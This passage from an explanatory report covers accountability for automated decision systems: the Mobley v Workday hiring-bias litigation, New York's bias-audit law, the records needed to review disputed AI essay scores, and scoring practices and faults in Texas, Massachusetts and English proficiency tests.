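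The first difficulty was that Workday had not rejected anyone in its own name. The court held that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because it didn't recruit candidates for employers. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, Workday could still be the employers' "agent" if they had delegated to it their usual job of rejecting and advancing applicants. The ruling matters beyond this case because Local Law 144 doesn't regulate vendors.

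The court has also let the age claim go forward on behalf of a group. According to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*, the group covers applicants over 40 whom employers have rejected through Workday's platform since September 2020, and applicants must opt in to join. The certification is conditional, so the court could still decide that the applicants' situations differ too much for one case.

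On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin mostly refused Workday's request to dismiss the latest version of the lawsuit. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that applicants in other states, seeking jobs outside California, can use California's anti-discrimination law. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains that this is because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from California. Lin also refused to dismiss a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in employment, but she dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused to let Workday immediately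 appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does, saying that its technology looks only at job qualifications and that it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups. Its statement includes no test results, and none appear to have become public through the case so far. If the results are as reassuring as Workday suggests, publishing them would help its customers as well as its defence. Results on age and disability would be the most useful, since a Local Law 144 audit covers neither.

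*Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms* describes three stages of a disparate impact claim, which challenges a practice for its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. Applicants must first show that a specific practice has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win if they identify an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would meet its needs without the same effect.

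An impact ratio is relevant only to the first stage. In the original example, 60 of 100 against 45 of 100 might be enough to start the argument. The employer would then need evidence that the tool is valid, meaning that it picks people who do the job well, and a judge would decide whether that evidence is good enough. The employer would not need this evidence for a tool that selected at random, because such a tool affects no group more than another.

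Litigation is also slow and haphazard. Three years after Mobley sued, the parties were still arguing over which claims could go ahead. Reporting on the June ruling suggests that such cases are rare partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used AI. Kistler's case against Eightfold avoids the need to prove bias by relying on credit reporting law. Private lawsuits have become more important since April 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority.

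### The case for bias audits, and how to make them work

Despite its weaknesses, the impact ratio is worth calculating because it costs little and works even on a model nobody can interpret. It can also reveal a pattern that nobody would notice in one person's file, such as the bias that people copied from an AI in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

Because the 32 companies' audits were public, the comptroller's staff could find faults in them and show that the city had missed those faults. *Null Compliance* argues that the law is most likely to bring change by making employers pause, measure their results and ask whether they need the tool. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York because of the law.

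Whether that helped applicants depends on what replaced the tool. A commenter on the city's draft rule argued that human screening is worse, because a recruiter glances at a CV for ten seconds and records no reasons. The commenter overstated the problem by calling such screening impossible to audit, since an employer can calculate selection rates for its recruiters in the same way as for a tool. *Null Compliance* recommends requiring employers to do this. An applicant who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.85 needs the same figure for human screeners to know which to prefer.

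Critics' most serious charge is that the audits reassure people without protecting them. An employer whose own ratio is 0.50 can post a ratio of 0.94 and describe the tool as independently audited, even though the tool may not predict job performance. There is no good public evidence that a Local Law 144 audit has led anyone to repair a biased tool. Some vendors may have done so quietly, but the law doesn't require them to report it.

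*Null Compliance* proposes requiring audits of every system that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it, and publishing all the reports in one place in the same format. Employers could then no longer avoid an audit by changing how much weight they say they give the score, and a missing report would be evidence of noncompliance.

The study also suggests a minimum ratio. Banning every tool that falls below it would be a mistake, because some harmless tools at small employers would fail by chance, and other tools would pass by becoming more lenient. It would be better to make an employer whose tool fell below 0.8 on a reasonable number of applicants stop using it, unless the employer could show that the tool predicts performance and that no fairer alternative would do as well. Requiring every employer to provide some evidence of validity would also catch a tool that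 rates applicants at random.

Employers also need a reason to test their systems for bias. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, doesn't require audits, but courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives careful employers some credit for testing, but it would be better still if the credit depended on what they did with the results, since an employer that finds a ratio of 0.5 and changes nothing has behaved worse than one that never checked.

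New York's law provides no remedy for people a faulty tool has already rejected. An employer that finds the fault in its yearly audit can replace the tool without reopening any applications.

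## What records let a disputed score be checked

The candidate who failed by half a point can ask for a review of her result, which New York's law doesn't give rejected applicants. An examiner could re-mark her essay using only the essay and the mark scheme. That may settle her result, but the board still won't know why the system gave her a 3 for content, or how many other candidates got a wrong mark for the same reason. To find out, the board needs other records, and it has to start keeping them before anyone complains.

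### What the board must have kept

| Record | What the board can't establish without it |
|---|---|
| The essay as she submitted it, and the text the system received | Whether the system scored her whole essay |
| The mark scheme in force that day | What level 3 meant when the system applied it |
| The full prompt, including any marked examples | Whether the system had the right question and mark scheme |
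| The exact model version and its settings | Which scorer produced the 3, and whether anyone can run it again |
| The raw output | Whether the model gave a 3 or other software misread its answer |
| The confidence estimate and any warning flags | Whether the board's own rules should have sent the essay to an examiner |
| Later adjustments, such as weights and rounding | How ratings of 3, 4 and 5 became a fail |
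| Human actions | Whether anyone judged the essay, and whether they saw the machine's mark first |
| The time of each step | Which other essays went through the system during the same fault |

Suppose she appeals and an examiner gives her content a 4, so she passes with 4.1. The board wants to know what went wrong. The stored text matches her essay and the prompt contains the right mark scheme, so neither explains the 3. The raw output reads "Opposing view: level 3. Content overall: level 4." The model had rated her content at 4, and the board's software copied the first number it found.

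The board can search its stored outputs for the same pattern and correct every affected mark, including those of candidates who never appealed. If it had kept only the final ratings, it would probably have blamed the model and might have replaced it without fixing the fault.

Storing these records costs little. If each typed essay and its output take up 20 kilobytes, 60,000 of them take up 1.2 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick, and the board needs to store the prompt only once per version. The board also has to be able to show that nobody edited the records after the complaint. One way is to compute a hash for each record, a short code that changes if any character in the record changes, and lodge the hashes with an outside body on the day of marking. The AI Act's logging duty leaves most of these choices to the provider and the board.

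### Why a second run can give a different score

If someone checks a disputed score by putting the essay through the system again, a language model may give a 4 where it first gave a 3, even though nobody has changed anything.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It calculates a number *z* for every possible next token and turns these numbers into probabilities:

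probability of token *i* = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens)

*T* is the temperature, which controls randomness. Suppose "3" and "4" are the only plausible ratings, and *z* is 0.2 higher for "3". The model writes "3" about 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 73% of the time at a temperature of 0.2. At 0, it always picks the token with the highest *z*, which should make the rating repeatable.

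Rerunning a language model on the same work can produce a different score because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. A machine that kept three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right as 100, because it would round down after adding each 0.4. If it added the two 0.4s first, it would get 101. Providers usually process several customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the model's billions of additions. When "3" and "4" are almost tied, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the model gives. If the model writes its reasons before its rating, one different word can also lead to a different comment and then a different rating.

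Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in 2025 by giving the open model Qwen3 235B the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. They got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the software so that the number of requests no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. A board could do the same if it runs its own model, but usually not if it rents a commercial one, and some reasoning models don't let customers set the temperature.

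Marks vary much less than wording between runs. Both AlGhamdi and Xue and colleagues found that Claude models can give the same papers almost identical marks each time, but even a small difference can change the result for an essay on the border between two levels.

The board can score each essay several times and take the median rating. This table shows how often the failed essay's median for content would be 4, if the runs are independent and each gives a 3 or a 4.

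| Chance of a 4 on one run | Median of 5 runs | Median of 11 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 1% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

Repetition works well when most runs give the same result. When the runs split almost evenly, even eleven don't settle much, and the board should treat the split as a reason to have an examiner read the essay. Repetition can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

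The board should also fix the number of runs in advance, or it could keep rerunning an appeal until it got the answer it wanted. A single rerun is a poor review because it only tests whether the scorer is repeatable. A second 3 suggests that it is and a 4 suggests that it isn't, but the board still wouldn't know what score the essay deserves.

### When the model changes

A new version of the model is a bigger problem than rounding, because it can move many marks in the same direction. Providers often offer a general model name that points to their newest version, as well as dated names that each point to a fixed version. If the board uses the general name, the model can change between Monday's essays and Tuesday's while the prompt and settings stay the same. Candidates in one exam would then be marked to two different standards, and a rerun in September would use a different model from the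 one that marked the disputed essay.

Using a dated version prevents this for as long as the provider keeps it running. Providers eventually retire old versions, so the board should get a written promise of access until the last appeal is over. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, the board can keep a copy.

To catch changes that nobody announced, the board can score a fixed set of reference scripts with known marks every day. Suppose it uses 200 scripts, and the change in rating from one version to the next has a standard deviation of 0.5 of a level. An average shift larger than about

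1.96 × 0.5 / √200 ≈ 0.07

of a level would then stand out from chance. The set needs second-language writers and unusual but correct answers in it, with a separate average for each. Reference scripts can reveal a change in marking without revealing its cause, which is the position of the overseer in Morley and Walland's scenario.

### Three possible scores for one Texas essay

Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated engine to score most written answers in its state school tests, known as STAAR. It deliberately changes the scorer during marking. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes the process in unusual detail for the 9.7 million answers in that spring's reading and writing tests.

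The contractor first trains two models for each question on answers from earlier trials and combines their results. After people mark a random sample of the live answers, it retrains the engine on that sample and rescores everything. An essay can therefore have scores from the original engine, the retrained engine and human readers. The human score counts if there is one, and otherwise the retrained engine's does. The engine that produced the final scores was a different version from the one that started the marking, even if, as state officials stress, it does not learn from one response to the next. A file that says only "scored by engine" would therefore not be enough for an appeal.

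About 28% of the answers went to human scorers, who did not see the engine's score. Roughly a third of these had been picked at random. Most of the others had a confidence estimate in the lowest tenth, and a smaller number had been flagged, for example for using words missing from the training answers. Two people read each essay in this group, and an expert settled any rating on which they differed by more than a point.

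Some flags gave an essay an automatic zero that no person reviewed. This happened if the essay had fewer than nine words or if at least 80% of it matched the reading passage, question or directions. Those two rules alone gave zeros to about 15% of third-grade essays, the work of more than 50,000 children. Most of the zeros were probably fair, since an essay of eight words or fewer contains little to credit.

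But the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), which the state wrote for schools a few months earlier, lists very short and copied answers among those the engine flags for trained human scorers. Either the rule changed between December and spring or the explanation simplified it. A parent who disputes a zero needs to know which rule the engine applied to that essay.

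### Rescoring in Texas

A Texas parent has to request a rescore through the school district. A person then marks the answer again, and under the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*, the district pays $50 if the score doesn't improve.

Requests to rescore STAAR reading tests in Texas rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026, according to *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026). More than 13,300 scores went up in 2026, about one for every five requests. Computers had originally given 58% of the raised scores, and people had given the other 42%.

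If computers still give nearly three quarters of all scores, the engine's 58% share of the corrections means that human scores were corrected disproportionately often. This doesn't prove that the engine marks better, because people get the borderline and unusual answers, and districts choose which scores to dispute. The state could make the comparison much fairer by publishing the number of requests, as well as the number of increases, for each kind of first marker.

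Dallas, the most vocal critic, submitted more than 5,400 answers for rescoring in 2025. About 35% received higher scores, compared with about 43% the year before, according to *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, from the teachers' association ATPE. Among Dallas third graders, the figure was 85%. "I consider two times a pattern," the Dallas superintendent, Stephanie Elizalde, says in the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. The state responded that the corrected tests were a small fraction of the more than 3 million reading tests students took that year.

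Neither figure is an error rate. Dallas presumably picked scores that looked too low, and a second marker will raise some of those even if both markers are equally good. The state's comparison counts every undisputed score as correct. The random sample is better evidence, and in spring 2024 every question met the agency's criteria for agreement on that sample. Still, good overall agreement can hide a cluster of bad scores, and 85% is high enough that someone should check the third-grade records one by one. Third grade also had the largest share of automatic zeros in 2024, so the flags would be a sensible place to start.

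Records can also show that the automated engine was not at fault. In 2026, content experts rescored some short typed answers, such as a single word or number, and nine campuses and five districts got better state ratings as a result. The Texas Tribune reports that the engine had scored none of these answers. The agency could say this only because it knew what had scored each one.

Rescoring on request favours districts that know about it and can risk the fee. Allison Matney of the Texas Center for School Accountability attributed the rise in requests to superintendents telling one another about the process. Since December 2025 the state has also automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). In the first round, districts received a report showing the original and updated scores side by side. A law passed in 2025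 makes the practice compulsory from the 2027–28 school year, and Texas Education Agency's *House Bill 8 Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) confirms that schools won't pay for it.

This is a good rule, given that the state told Menchaca that scoring all essays by hand would cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. But like any review of borderline results, it can miss a good essay that got a zero.

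### The Massachusetts fault

In 2025, a technical fault led Massachusetts's AI scoring to give wrong marks to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the state's school tests, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report.

A teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some pupils' preliminary scores didn't fit their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, re-rated three of the essays. Two scores were off by one and two points, and she raised the third from zero to six out of seven. The district told the state, whose testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state says it resolved the problem in early August, before families normally receive full reports. It also reviewed the scores of randomly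 selected batches again.

The teacher could catch the fault because the state gives districts preliminary results and a period to report discrepancies, and because she could compare the essays with their scores. If she had seen only the scores, she would have had no reason to doubt the zero.

People also mark 10% of the essays after the AI has done so, to check for discrepancies. If the state chose that 10% at random, it should have included about 140 of the faulty essays, and the chance that it included none is almost zero. Yet the state says it learned of the problem during the period for reporting discrepancies. Most likely, the faulty essays were too few to noticeably change the overall agreement figure, since they would have made up only about 0.2% of the essays that people checked. A rule that sent every large gap between the two marks, such as a zero and a six, to a supervisor the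 same day would have had a much better chance of catching them. The check may also have come too late, or the sample may not have been random.

The only public explanation is a temporary "technical issue", so districts can't tell from it whether the fault lay in the model, the text it received or the software that recorded its scores. Cognia must have had some way to identify the affected essays, and if the fault was temporary, the times of scoring would have been the natural place to look. The published numbers also need checking, because the state said one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is an average of nearly ten each.

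Crocker-Roberge suggested that checking 10% may not be enough for high-stakes results. A larger sample would help find rarer faults, but in this case the state would have gained more from acting on individual discrepancies in the sample it already had.

### Three English tests

Universities accept the Duolingo English Test, Pearson's PTE Academic and IELTS as evidence of a person's English, and some governments accept certain of them for visas. The tests compete for the same candidates, so what their owners write about scoring is partly advertising.

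Automated models produce Duolingo's scores, which then go through what Duolingo calls a secure scoring and certification process. People look at every test, but the company's guide for test takers describes their job as ensuring the integrity of the result, which means looking for cheating. They don't give a second opinion on the writing. The same guide claims that the grading engine understands language ability the way expert raters do, but this is unproven until someone tests it on essays where the engine and the raters disagree.

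Duolingo publishes a good deal about its methods and dates some of it. A Duolingo paper on scoring (2024) describes the test as of 1 July 2024 and warns that the description may not fully fit earlier versions. More test owners should do this, so that a candidate disputing a score from May 2024, for example, knows she needs an older document. She would still need the records of her own test to find out how her score was produced.

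PTE Academic also relies heavily on automated scoring for speaking and writing, although in 2025 Pearson added human scoring of the content of some longer answers. Candidates can pay for a rescore. They have reason to ask whether a person or the engine will do it, because an engine that always gives the same mark to the same answer will repeat any mistake.

IELTS uses human examiners for writing and speaking. A candidate who disagrees with a result can pay for a senior examiner to mark the work again, and gets the fee back if the score changes. On its website, IELTS argues that automated marking needs a high degree of human oversight, with test owners continuously comparing the machine's marks with those of several certified examiners and passing answers to a person when confidence is low. The advice is sensible, but it also favours IELTS, whose rivals depend more on machines. One of the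 owners of IELTS employs Morley and Walland.

### How long to keep the records, and who may see them

Keeping the records in the table above is easier to justify for three months than for ten years. Exam essays can be very personal. Texas has a system that gives school staff access to answers flagged for potentially troubling content, because children sometimes write about things that adults need to act on. A board that keeps such essays indefinitely, with names attached, puts at risk the people the records are supposed to protect. If the board rents its model, it also has to know how long the provider keeps copies of the essays.

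Deleting records too early is also a problem. If a fault is noticed only when the next year's results look odd, it will be about twelve months old, and a board that kept its logs for the AI Act's minimum of six months would already have deleted the relevant ones. Texas keeps its reports available to districts for one year, which would just about cover that case.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the full record until appeals have closed and the next year's results are out. The board could then replace names with codes, store the key separately, and delete the essays later. It would keep the ratings, model version, flags and times, along with any group data it may lawfully hold for bias audits. The board could still use these records to find out whether one model version had marked second-language writers down, but it could no longer re-mark their essays. Until the essays are deleted, codes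 don't fully protect candidates, because an essay about a candidate's own family may identify her without a name.

Keeping test questions secret can also conflict with letting people check scores. After the first tests with the new engine, in December 2023, Texas did not release the questions or the students' answers because it might reuse the questions. According to the Texas Education Agency's *December 2023 STAAR Extended Constructed Responses* (2024), district staff could view essays by appointment, but only those that had scored zero, so someone who thought a 2 should have been a 4 could not see the essay. At the appointment, staff could not ask about the scoring, have the mark scheme explained or request a rescore.

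Texas is far more open about its spring tests. It releases the questions, so it needs new ones every year. Since spring 2026, staff have also been able to download students' written answers for a whole class, school or district, according to Texas Education Agency (2025). Duolingo draws on a large bank of questions and adapts the test to each person, so publishing the questions would be much more damaging. It does include a sample of the candidate's writing and speaking with the results, so a university can at least compare the score with some of the work.

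Most disputes don't require the board to publish its questions. The board could let the candidate read her own essay and ratings under supervision, and give the question, prompt and raw output to an independent examiner who has promised to keep them secret. That examiner needs the power to order a new mark and make the board search for other essays with the same fault.
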